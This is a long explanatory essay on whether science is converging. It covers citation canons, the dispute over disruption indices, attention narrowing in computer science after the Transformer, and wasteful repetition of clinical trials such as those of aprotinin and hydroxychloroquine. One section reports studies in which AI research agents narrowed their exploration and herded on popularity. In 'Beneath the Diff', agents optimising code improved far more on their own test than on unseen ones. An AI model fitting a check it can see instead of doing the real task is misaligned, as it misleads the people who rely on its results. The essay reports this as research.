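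The most-cited article in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. Chu and Evans mention this example and concede that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant over that period. The article describes a way to measure protein in a sample with a dye. Laboratories cite it because they use the method, so its rank is weak evidence of whether the field's theories have changed.

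*It's all too much* (2021), an editorial in Physics Today, considered whether method papers could fully explain why the same papers stay the most cited, since citations to a useful method rise with the number of people using it. It rejected this explanation for physics because the most-cited papers in Applied Physics Letters, a leading journal, are not method papers. One of them helped its author win a share of the Nobel Prize for the blue LED. This evidence comes from only one journal, and the mix may be different in biology. Sorting each field's 50 most-cited papers into methods, findings and theories would help settle the question.

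The most-cited papers in a field can also stay the same because they are still the best ones to build on. Chu and Evans doubt that any early set of papers could remain the best basis for exploring a field for many decades, but this is a judgement that their data do not test. They also point to evidence that similar scientific gains now take much more effort and money. That increase has other possible explanations, including the loss of easy discoveries, which economists represent with a low φ.

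### The dispute over disruption

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that longer reference lists alone lower disruption scores. The average article in Nature had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Suppose that, in the earlier example, longer lists raise the number of later papers that cite the study's references but not the study itself from 40 to 190. The score drops from 0.04 to 0.01, although the same papers cite the study as before. Longer lists also make papers that cite a study more likely to cite one of its references too, which can turn a positive score negative.

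Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and adjusted for such changes. The remaining trend in disruption was negligible, with a slight rise after 2005.

A second problem is missing data, because a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. This problem became part of a dispute over a study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which first circulated as *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) and appeared in Nature in 2023. The study covered 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010, and found that both had become far less disruptive.

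Vincent Holst and colleagues published a critique in Nature in August 2026. The Economist reports that they checked a random sample of 100 papers that supposedly had no references and found that 93 had some. Such errors were more common among older papers, which made the past look more disruptive than it was. According to the critics' university, VUB (2026), almost the entire decline in disruptiveness disappears once the errors are corrected. The critics conclude only that the original study gives no reliable basis for saying science has become less groundbreaking, not that it has become more so.

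Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline also appears in the critics' own database. Even when they excluded every paper lacking references, the average paper's disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the items they could classify in that database were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 For Dummies guides. Of the 100 papers the critics had sampled, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

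This last check is reassuring about Chu and Evans's results, which also use the Web of Science. The figure of 15.5 percentile points is less reassuring. Petersen and colleagues object to percentiles because most scores are so close together that a trivial change can move a paper past many others. But Park and colleagues also report a fall in the raw score, about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Some decline in the score therefore seems likely to remain after correcting for missing references. It is still unclear whether that decline reflects a change in ideas or a change in how people write reference lists.

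*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Some don't use citations and instead compare the wording of patents, the features of mobile phones or the sound of Brazilian dance music. But Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile the list, and many of the studies use versions of the same index. One study listed as reporting a decline is an earlier paper in which Petersen attributes the decline to citation inflation.

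The dispute affects only the two of Chu and Evans's six predictions that are about disruption. Missing references and short reference lists are both more common in early years, when most fields were also smaller, so either could make small fields look more disruptive than they were. The other four predictions depend on how many citations papers receive, so they have to be judged separately.

### A small field that doubles every year or two

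By these figures, there is little sign of a fixed canon in a field with 1,000 papers a year. The order of its leading papers changes a good deal from year to year, and about half of its new papers have a positive disruption score. If the field's output doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 papers a year in less than seven years. If it doubled every two years, it would get there in about 13.

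Chu and Evans compared fields by annual output and did not study such fast growth separately. A field that gets large in seven years may behave differently from one that took fifty. In a field that doubles every year, about half of the papers are less than a year old. Hardly any have had the nine years that a successful paper typically needed in a small field, so the canon has to come from recent work that people picked out quickly.

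Early papers may have an advantage in citations. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) traced 72 fields on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers before journals review them. Papers received the most citations on average if they appeared while their field's share of all new papers was still rising. The pattern was similar when Singh and colleagues counted only the first five years of citations, so having more time to collect citations doesn't fully explain it. Early papers may be better, or they may be cited more because they are already there when newcomers need something to cite.

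The size of a small field is also hard to measure. The Web of Science treats artificial intelligence as one subject, and Chu and Evans lacked a good way to divide such subjects further. A specialist in a topic with 500 papers a year may have to follow the tens of thousands published in the wider subject too, and the study cannot show which number matters more for overload.

Wu and colleagues also list artificial intelligence as an exception. In one study of 646,100 AI papers, average disruptiveness fell until 2014 and then rose as deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, took over. Another study, based on the content of papers instead of their citations, found a decline. Even a real rise would not rule out crowding, because disruption scores go up whenever people cite a new paper and ignore earlier work. This includes cases where they all turn to the same new paper, as much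 of computer science did with the Transformer, a neural-network design.

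## Computer science after the Transformer: convergence on a winning method

The Transformer dates from 2017, and nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it. Computer science is a good field in which to study convergence because there is little doubt about which method won or when it appeared. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked the field through 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025. Chu and Evans had argued that the number of papers keeps the same work dominant. Lu and colleagues, who include Evans, argue instead that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would have come.

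### How far attention narrowed

Lu and colleagues took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, those that were frequent there but rare in other abstracts from the same year. They counted how many papers shared each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of those counts, the measure of inequality that Chu and Evans used for citations. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Inequality in citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025.

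The keyword measure showed no lasting change before 2017, although the field had been growing for decades and had begun turning to deep learning after 2012. Growth alone is therefore a poor explanation for the later rise.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences, dates the turn to language models later. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword up to 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19 percent of that year's papers. The earlier narrowing of keywords probably had a broader cause, perhaps the spread of deep learning into more areas. Papers without a language-model keyword lost share between 2022 and 2025, but their number nearly doubled.

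### Who moved into AI

Lu and colleagues sorted papers into AI, systems and theory, and labelled each author every year with the subfield where they published most. They counted a change of label as a move. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 percent were into AI.

Every move into AI starts outside it, so if arrivals and departures had been equal, at most half of all moves could have ended in AI. The actual figure means that arrivals exceeded departures by at least 70,000. But it covers the whole period since 1990, so it does not show that the Transformer sped up the migration. The AI category is also broad and includes fuzzy logic and QR codes.

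In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, researchers were most likely to move 31.8 years after their first publication and at the 82nd percentile of earlier publication output. Someone who first published at 25 would reach that peak at almost 57, although Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as a mid-career researcher of moderate standing. The peak in standing also depends on how standing is measured. When Lu and colleagues used citations, their coefficients put the peak above the 100th percentile, so the chance of moving kept rising with standing. Other results held up better: people were less likely to move the longer they had worked in a subfield, and more likely to move after years without publishing.

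These records do not show whether the migrants were herding or had seen good evidence for the new methods.

### Less confident reviewers

Newcomers to a subfield also become its reviewers. Lu and colleagues analysed 73,089 reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 45 conferences and workshops between 2017 and 2025. Reviewers' average stated confidence in their assessments, converted to a common scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.9 to 2.9, with declines at both AI and non-AI venues. Lu and colleagues suggest that the pool of reviewers filled with newcomers, that more papers used AI methods outside the reviewers' expertise, and that organisers found it harder to match papers to experts.

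The mix of reviews changed over the same period. All reviews from before 2021 come from one machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and most other venues enter the data only in 2023 or 2024. Some of the fall in confidence could come from adding conferences whose reviewers were less confident to begin with. The same problem affects the finding that toxic comments became more common after 2017, except for a sharp drop in 2021. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to a move by NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, to a more public reviewing website that year, but NeurIPS reviews also first enter the data in 2021.

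Lu and colleagues add that acceptance increasingly resembles a coin flip. Confidence scores cannot establish that, because they do not measure whether two sets of reviewers would have accepted the same papers.

### A simulation of heavier review loads

Several conferences, including ICLR, now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues used a simulation to show how such a rule could narrow what a field accepts. The simulation repeats four steps for 120 rounds.

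1. Each of 100 scientists has a position on a two-dimensional map of topics and submits papers close to it. Five prolific scientists start near one another and submit about 20 papers a round. The other 95 start widely scattered and submit about two each.
2. Every paper gets three reviewers. The simulation favours scientists whose tastes lie near the paper's topic and, when the rule is on, scientists who submitted more papers.
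3. Reviewers mark a paper down for being far from their own taste and, much less heavily, for being far from its author's expertise. The top quarter gets in.
4. Scientists' interests drift towards the topics of their own papers, with a rejected paper counting a tenth as much as an accepted one. Their tastes as reviewers follow.

Without the rule, and before any matching by topic, the five prolific scientists make up 5 percent of the reviewing pool. The moderate version of the rule gives each scientist a weight of 1 plus three times the number of papers they submitted. A typical prolific scientist then has a weight of 61 and a typical regular one a weight of 7, so the five together have about 31 percent of the total. As a result, accepted papers cluster more tightly around those five scientists' tastes, and the whole community's interests converge sooner.

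Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. The prolific scientists agree with one another from the start, and distance from a reviewer's taste counts against a paper 7.5 times as much as the same distance from its author's expertise. If prolific authors had varied tastes, or reviewers cared more about quality, giving those authors more reviewing would narrow the field less. Lu and colleagues offer the simulation as an illustration that the mechanism can work, not as a forecast. They did not try to measure the effect of the real rules, because the rules arrived at the same time as the boom in language models.

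### Counting the births and deaths of ideas

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust a field rests mainly on counting nouns. Lu and colleagues treat each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. The idea is born in its first stable year and dies after three consecutive years without being stable, though it can revive later.

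Suppose a noun appears in 4 papers in 2012, 12 in 2013, 30 a year from 2014 to 2018, and hardly any after that. The noun is born in 2013 and dies in 2020. Its last stable year is 2017, because 2018 has enough papers but 2019 does not.

The share of new ideas jumped around 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet began deep learning's rise, and again after the Transformer. It declined after each jump. The second jump gave AI a bigger lead over the rest of computer science, where the share of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level. More ideas also died out after breakthroughs, sometimes with a delay.

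Lu and colleagues then counted all the living ideas each year. They fitted a curve borrowed from ecology, which rises in an S-shape towards a ceiling, or carrying capacity, and may then decline. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of living ideas later fell below it. The drop was slight after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the count has begun to bend downwards before reaching the new ceiling.

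The curve fitting is weak evidence for this pattern. Each curve has six adjustable numbers, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six yearly counts, so the curve could fit almost any data. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period after 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. Their data also come from a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, which probably lacks many of that year's papers, and this would make ideas appear to die out.

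Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas. The Transformer relies on a technique called attention, but because "attention" was already a common word, its new use would not count as a birth. The name of a new dataset would count if enough papers mentioned it. Repeating the analysis with phrases instead of single nouns gave the same rise and fall, which answers part of this objection. The ten-paper threshold is a separate problem, because a rare word reaches it more easily as the literature grows.

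Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology. The number of new ideas peaked as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, matured in the 2010s, and peaked again, less strongly, after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The microscopy came from academic laboratories, so the cycle does not seem to depend on companies setting the agenda. After AlphaFold, however, the number of living ideas grew much more strongly than the number of new ones, so its effect was not simply to exhaust ideas. It probably revived work on proteins that researchers had almost given up on.

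Even if the counts are right, they do not show that exhaustion delays the next breakthrough. The Transformer came five years after AlexNet, and the language-model boom came about five years after that.

### When convergence pays

When a field finds a method that works, it has good reason to put more people on it, since they can find improvements that a few scattered teams would miss. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes a contest in which 733 programmers wrote software to analyse genetic sequences. Some could see and reuse one another's intermediate solutions, while others worked without communicating. The programmers who shared solutions crowded onto the most successful early approaches and tried fewer alternatives, yet they did better. The problem was relatively simple, and Wu, Li and Evans think a complex one might reverse the result, because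 early success would be a poorer guide to final success.

Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they worry about whether enough other ideas will survive to produce a successor, since nobody can reliably identify the successor in advance. Deep learning was a minority approach for decades before it became dominant.

Biomedicine offers older evidence on how this trade-off changes as a field matures. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) analysed millions of articles published over 30 years. They built a network that linked two molecules if they appeared in the same document (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015). Most researchers studied the neighbourhood of a few central, well-known molecules, and this preference grew stronger over time.

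The researchers then tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer. The science writer Philip Ball reports in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that they judged each strategy by how many experiments it needed to uncover a given share of the known links. Staying close to important molecules worked well in a young field, but in a mature field the better strategies were riskier and involved looking for more distant connections.

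Wu, Li and Evans add that much of the waste came from unpublished failures, so other teams retested the same wrong hypotheses. Yet a popular molecule was still more likely than a neglected one to be useful in a new setting. Individual and collective interests therefore conflicted, as they did for Kitcher's chemists. A researcher who needed steady results had good reason to choose the popular molecule, even when the field would have gained more from someone trying the neglected one.

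The companion study found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link than to report a new one, and that this ratio hardly changed in 25 years. Some of those repeats must have been useful replication, but the ratio does not distinguish replication from duplicated work.

Outside experts quoted in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) are cautious about the explanation. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, says an observational study cannot show whether career incentives or sound scientific judgement led researchers to play safe. The statistician John Ioannidis says gradual progress and synthesis are sometimes worth more than disruptive innovation. The efficiency measure also counts links without accounting for how useful each one proves to be.

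Researchers in a smaller field showed a similar preference for familiar subjects. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) traced three decades of discoveries about interactions between the genes and proteins of baker's yeast, and found that this preference slowed innovation. Even so, the set of most connected genes and proteins changed far more often than chance would predict, so the field did not stay fixed on the same subjects.

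### Do AI research agents narrow the search?

AI agents can now propose and run experiments, so they could explore what people neglect or add to the crowding. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had five kinds of agent generate 219,655 research ideas across 155 areas of science. In each run, they gave the agent five published papers and asked for something novel. They then represented the meaning of each idea numerically and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area.

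| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out than the human papers, and the pattern held in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Part of this modest gap may come from shared wording, since the same five models wrote all the proposals. Four of the models were also fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest set of ideas, so a stronger model does not necessarily produce more varied ideas.

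Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas had a research question absent from the starting papers, whereas 90.4 percent proposed a new method. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar split. Its agents followed the directions people were pursuing, but their choices matched people's far more on what to study and why than on how to study it. Agents like these would crowd the popular questions but add some variety of method, which Kitcher's chemists lacked.

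That variety can fade when an agent works on one problem for a long time. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents edited code repeatedly, keeping each edit that improved a test score. The tasks included training a small language model and improving a prompt. Over 500 rounds, the agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, scores had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on the agents' own test as on tests they had not seen, so the agents were not converging on better methods. Favouring neglected kinds of change, rejecting near-repeats and undoing work that failed a separate check reduced the loss of variety by 69 percent.

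*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes the same tendency at the start of a project. In trial runs, agents often explored too little before committing to an approach. The researchers then set a 48-hour minimum for exploration, which a second agent could waive, but the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. By contrast, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes its agents' methods as diverse and their empirical results as consistent.

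The agents in these studies narrowed their search without copying one another. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests whether agents also herd. In the main experiment, 1,000 agents running the same OpenAI model read the abstracts of 114 economics papers and chose which they would read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten communities of 100. In five communities, each agent could also see how many earlier agents had picked each paper.

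Agents who saw these counts chose 14.32 papers on average, compared with 17.29 for the others. Together they covered 73 of the papers instead of 90. In a typical community with visible counts, about 13 papers received 80 percent of the choices, compared with about 23 without them. The overall rankings were nearly the same, so the choices narrowed mostly around papers that the model already tended to choose.

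A second experiment isolated the effect of popularity. Chupilkin used 20 papers of middling appeal in 20 new communities. In each community, a random half of the papers started with five fictitious selections. Later agents chose a paper 60 percent of the time when it had these selections and 14 percent when it did not.

These agents were all the same model reading the same abstracts, whereas Ann and Bob had each run a separate test, so even a real earlier choice would have added little evidence. This was not in the agents' instructions. The agents were also only planning what to read, with nothing at stake for them, and might be harder to sway when choosing an experiment.

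Working in isolation does not prevent duplication. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six agents that worked separately on improving the training of a small language model. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, which was to halve the amount of data processed in each training step. Duplicates used about a third of the budget. The isolated agents reached an error score of 0.9833 after 50 different experiments. A coordinated team reached a better score of 0.9777, but it ran 71 different experiments. In *MACC*, Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) expect such waste to grow as independent organisations add agents. They propose a shared record of experiments, including intermediate results and attempts to reproduce them.

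The coordinated team in *AutoScientists* already had something similar. Its agents shared their successful changes and a list of dead ends, whereas Chupilkin's agents saw only what others had chosen.

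## Clinical trials: when repeating a study stops being useful

Counting repeated studies, such as those of protein structures or links between molecules, cannot distinguish waste from useful checking. The two are easier to tell apart in medicine, because many clinical trials test whether the same treatment helps similar patients and report the result as a number. Statisticians can combine those numbers and calculate how much each new trial changed the overall result.

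### What each new trial adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of similar studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. In a cumulative meta-analysis, researchers add the trials in order of publication, recalculating the estimate after each one. This shows what anyone who pooled the evidence at the time could have known.

The uncertainty in the pooled estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the total number of patients. Suppose researchers are testing a drug to prevent blood transfusions in an operation where about half of patients need a transfusion. Every trial has 400 patients, half on the drug and half on a placebo, and the pooled estimate is always a reduction of 5 percentage points in the share of patients who need a transfusion. The ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals, the usual statistical margin of error.

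| Trials pooled | Patients | Margin of error (points) | Range for the reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | ±10.0 | −5.0 to 15.0 |
| 2 | 800 | ±7.1 | −2.1 to 12.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | ±4.5 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| 19 | 7,600 | ±2.29 | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| 20 | 8,000 | ±2.24 | 2.8 to 7.2 |

The second trial narrows the margin of error by 2.9 points and the twentieth by only 0.06, though both cost the same. After five trials the range no longer includes zero, so the drug very probably works. More trials could still matter if the decision depends on how well it works. Surgeons who would use the drug only if it prevented at least 3 transfusions per 100 patients would need about 25 trials to be sure.

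The square-root rule assumes that the trials measure the same effect and that their errors are independent. If all 20 trials share a flaw that exaggerates the benefit by 3 points, the pooled estimate will have a narrow margin of error but will still be 3 points too high.

Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. One of the earliest covered streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced the odds of death by about 26 percent, with a range from 8 to 41 percent. By 1988, researchers had run another 25 trials with 34,542 patients, which narrowed the range but barely changed the estimate. A cautious doctor in 1973 might have wanted to know whether the true figure was nearer 8 or 41 percent, but patients in the later control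 groups went without a drug that probably saved lives.

Clarke and colleagues looked for instructive examples, not a representative sample of trials, so their collection doesn't show how common such waste is.

### Sixty-four trials of aprotinin

The drug aprotinin reduces bleeding during surgery. Clarke and colleagues summarise a 2005 cumulative meta-analysis by Fergusson and colleagues, which covered 64 trials of the drug in heart surgery. Fergusson and colleagues measured the effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of needing a transfusion with the drug divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean in a hospital where half of untreated patients need a transfusion.

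| Date | Trials | Patients | Pooled odds ratio | Treated patients needing a transfusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 | 22 | 0.03 | 3% |
| June 1992 | 12 | about 2,500 | 0.25 | 20% |
| June 2002 | 64 | more than 8,000 | 0.34 | 25% |

The first trial of aprotinin greatly exaggerated its benefit. By the twelfth, the estimate had settled, and it was already clear that the drug prevented many transfusions. The next 52 trials enrolled more than 5,000 patients over ten years and moved the estimate from 20 percent to 25 percent.

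Later researchers paid little attention to the earlier trials. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, part of a public guide to medical research, the share of earlier trials that each new report cited fell from a high of 33 percent to 10 percent. Some of that fall reflects the growing number of trials, since a report that cites six covers half of 12 earlier trials but only a tenth of 60. None of the reports cited the systematic reviews that had already gathered these trials, which is harder to excuse. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median trial.

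Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, identified the largest study in a later review of aprotinin, with 1,784 patients, as observational and not randomised. The published paper had described random assignment, but its senior author later checked the files and agreed that it did not meet modern standards. This appears to be the same large trial that so few later reports cited. It came out in 1992, so it probably supplied most of the 2,500 patients behind that year's "clear" answer, with only about 700 coming from the other eleven trials. Some of the repeats that followed were therefore more useful than they appear in the table, because they confirmed the answer in patients who really had been assigned at random, though this would not have taken 52 trials.

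Rosén objected mainly that the trials had answered the question about bleeding but not the one about deaths. Of 51 randomised trials in the later review, only seven were designed to study deaths, and none was large enough to detect a difference. Most did not state how long the researchers had followed their patients. The pooled result was compatible with anything from a third fewer deaths to a fifth more.

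Fergusson, Hébert and Mazer (2008), in *A comparison of aprotinin and lysine analogues in high-risk cardiac surgery*, compared aprotinin with two other drugs in 2,331 patients. Within 30 days, 6.0 percent of the aprotinin group had died, against 3.9 and 4.0 percent in the other two groups. The safety board stopped the trial early, and European regulators suspended aprotinin.

In a reply to Rosén, David Henry, who had led the review, noted that his updated analysis still found no increase in deaths compared with a placebo or no treatment. He conceded that small trials might have failed to report some deaths, which would hide a real difference. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency judged the 2008 trial unreliable, citing problems with the use of blood thinners and the exclusion of some patients' data. It recommended allowing aprotinin again for a narrower group of patients.

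By then, doctors had known for about 20 years that aprotinin reduced bleeding, but they still disagreed about whether it raised the risk of death. A trial needs about 3,700 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 4 to 6 percent. The trials after the twelfth had enrolled more patients than that in total, but they mainly measured bleeding again.

### Hydroxychloroquine in 2020

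Unlike the researchers who repeated the aprotinin trials, teams running COVID-19 trials in the first months of the pandemic had hardly any earlier results to read, and they ran their trials at the same time. In *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020) found 683 trials of treatments or preventive measures from the first 100 days. Half had a target of 118 participants or fewer. About 110 tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug.

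Researchers had reasonable grounds for trying hydroxychloroquine. Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, mention promising laboratory results, a well-documented safety record and the convenience of a tablet. The trial counts don't show whether each team weighed that evidence for itself or followed the others, so they are better evidence of crowding than of herding.

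By the end of 2021, public registries listed 192 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine as COVID-19 treatments, according to *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials* (Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2024). Of those that stated a target size, 44 percent aimed for 100 patients or fewer. By October 2022, 70 percent of the trials had no public results. Eight teams had registered their trials after a major review in February 2021 found little or no effect on deaths and advised against further trials.

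Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 hydroxychloroquine trials with 10,012 patients, including unpublished results requested from the investigators. The median trial had 95 patients. The pooled odds of death were 11 percent higher with the drug (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 20 percent).

A trial with 95 patients could not have found this. If a quarter of untreated patients die, as in the largest trial, a 95-patient trial measures the effect on deaths to within about 17 percentage points either way. It would have roughly a 9 percent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cut deaths from 25 to 20 percent. Even if the drug halved deaths, the result would miss statistical significance about two times in three. Nobody died in either group in 12 of the 26 trials, so those trials contributed almost nothing to the comparison.

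Small trials can be more informative when they measure an outcome that nearly every patient reaches. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* (2025) compared 190 patients who took the drug at home with 194 who received usual care. Seven patients on the drug and six on usual care went to hospital or died, a result compatible with anything from a 64 percent fall in the odds to a tripling. The trial could detect a difference in recovery time, with a median of seven days on the drug and nine without it. But the patients knew which treatment they were getting, which may have influenced when they reported feeling better.

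Pooling the results of many small trials can, in principle, be almost as informative as running one large trial. A trial of 2,900 patients has a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25 to 20 percent, and about 31 trials of 95 patients would have as many patients in total. But pooling works only if the teams finish, report their results and measure the same thing in similar patients, and most of the hydroxychloroquine teams did not manage this. Of the 28 trials in the wider analysis by Axfors and colleagues, which included chloroquine, only two had reached their target sizes, which were 30 and 40 patients.

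Two large trials, RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's Solidarity, supplied about two-thirds of the hydroxychloroquine patients and nearly 90 percent of the deaths. Because precision depends mostly on the number of deaths, adding the other 24 trials narrowed the margin of error by only about 5 percent.

Those trials also used up patients whom other researchers needed. According to a count by the news site STAT and the start-up Applied XL, reported in Managed Healthcare Executive, trials of the two malaria drugs planned to enrol 237,000 of the 685,000 volunteers in all COVID-19 studies. A volunteer in yet another hydroxychloroquine trial was usually not available to test something else.

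### A test for repeats

Repeating a trial is worthwhile if the chance that it will change a decision, multiplied by the value of that change, exceeds the trial's cost. Suppose 10,000 patients a year take a drug that doctors believe is safe, but that would kill 1 in 100 of them if the doctors were wrong. A repeat with a 5 percent chance of uncovering this harm would prevent an average of five deaths a year. With a 0.01 percent chance, it would prevent an average of one death a century.

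Nobody can usually calculate these numbers exactly, but four conditions make a repeat more likely to earn its cost.

- Real doubt remains, and the repeat is big enough to reduce it. Researchers ran 16 small trials over 23 years to see whether steroids helped patients with head injuries. Clarke and colleagues report that these left it unclear whether the treatment saved lives or cost them, until one very large trial showed that it increased deaths.
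- Its errors are independent of the first study's. A new team using different equipment or methods can catch a mistake that the original team would make again.
- It covers a new setting. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, a 2020 review, objected that hydroxychloroquine's failure in hospital patients did not prove that it could not prevent infection.
- A wrong answer would be costly. This affects how much doubt people should tolerate. A 2 percent chance of error may be acceptable for a drug that shortens a cold, but not for one that might kill.

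Meeting one condition is not always enough to justify repeating a study. The trial of hydroxychloroquine in patients treated at home covered a setting with little earlier evidence, but it was too small to settle whether the drug kept people out of hospital. A study is also not worth repeating if hardly any doubt is left, even when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

Whether a repeated trial is useful depends on the reason for repeating it as well as on the experiment itself. After 1992, another small trial of aprotinin's effect on transfusions was close to duplicated work. But a large trial of the same drug in the same kind of operation, designed to count deaths, would have answered a serious question that was still open.

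The test also applies outside medicine. It explains why a second crystal structure can count as replication, while a second computer-checked proof usually does not.

### Nobody knows in advance which answers will last

Cumulative meta-analysis benefits from hindsight. The twelfth aprotinin trial looks like a natural place to stop because the next 52 trials agreed with it, but researchers in 1992 did not have those results.

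Early trials tend to overestimate how well treatments work, according to an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses cited by Clarke and colleagues. Researchers may choose patients who are likely to respond, or leave disappointing results unpublished. In 11 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed adolescents, the pooled benefit shrank steadily as evidence accumulated, perhaps partly because later trials used stricter methods and more ordinary clinics. Another study in the collection found that estimates took a median of four trials to come within 10 percent of their final value, but that it was hard to know which ones would keep changing.

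One response is to set a stopping point with a margin for such errors. Trial sequential analysis estimates how many patients a meta-analysis needs, much as researchers plan the size of a single trial, and requires stronger evidence for a conclusion reached early. *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* (Elliott, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 60 trials of a hands-on treatment for chronic back pain. For comparisons with other non-surgical treatments, there was enough evidence about physical function after one month by 2002, and about pain by 2004. Researchers then published 28 more trials that measured function and 27 that measured pain, the latest in 2024.

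Even this method can give an answer that later changes. When Elliott and colleagues compared the treatment with a sham version, the evidence that it reduced pain passed the threshold in 2013 but fell back below it in 2017, after one trial reported a reduction of 47 points, compared with an average of 3.5 in the others. That trial made the results so inconsistent that the estimated number of patients needed was 1,902, compared with 316 without it. Elliott and colleagues consider the trial potentially untrustworthy. Cochrane, which publishes many of medicine's systematic reviews, advises against using the method in primary meta-analyses. Elliott and colleagues reply that they used it only to supplement an existing meta-analysis.

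These problems are a good reason to run a second trial, and often a fifth or a tenth, but a weak reason to run a fiftieth, especially when its designers have not looked at the first 49. Clarke and colleagues ask researchers to review the existing evidence before starting a new trial and explain what is still missing. They do not want to ban new trials after an apparently certain result.

### Parallel attempts as insurance

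Researchers may also have good reason to duplicate each other's work before anyone has a result, because any one team may fail. If each of n teams has a chance p of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Teams | Each has a 5% chance | Each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 10% | 96% |
| 5 | 23% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 40% | over 99.99% |
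| 20 | 64% | over 99.99% |

Going from five teams to ten raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points on the hard problem but by only 0.03 points on the easy one, so eight or nine of the ten teams on the easy problem would be more useful elsewhere. Parallel attempts are therefore most useful on difficult problems with a valuable solution, such as growing a crystal of an important protein.

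Teams that use the same method can also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a method cannot work, and that each team using it has a 10 percent chance of success if it can. Each team's overall chance is still 5 percent, but 50 teams have only about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, not the 92 percent that the formula gives. If the teams tried different methods, their failures would be more nearly independent. In early 2020, this was a reason to test many drugs instead of testing one drug a hundred times.

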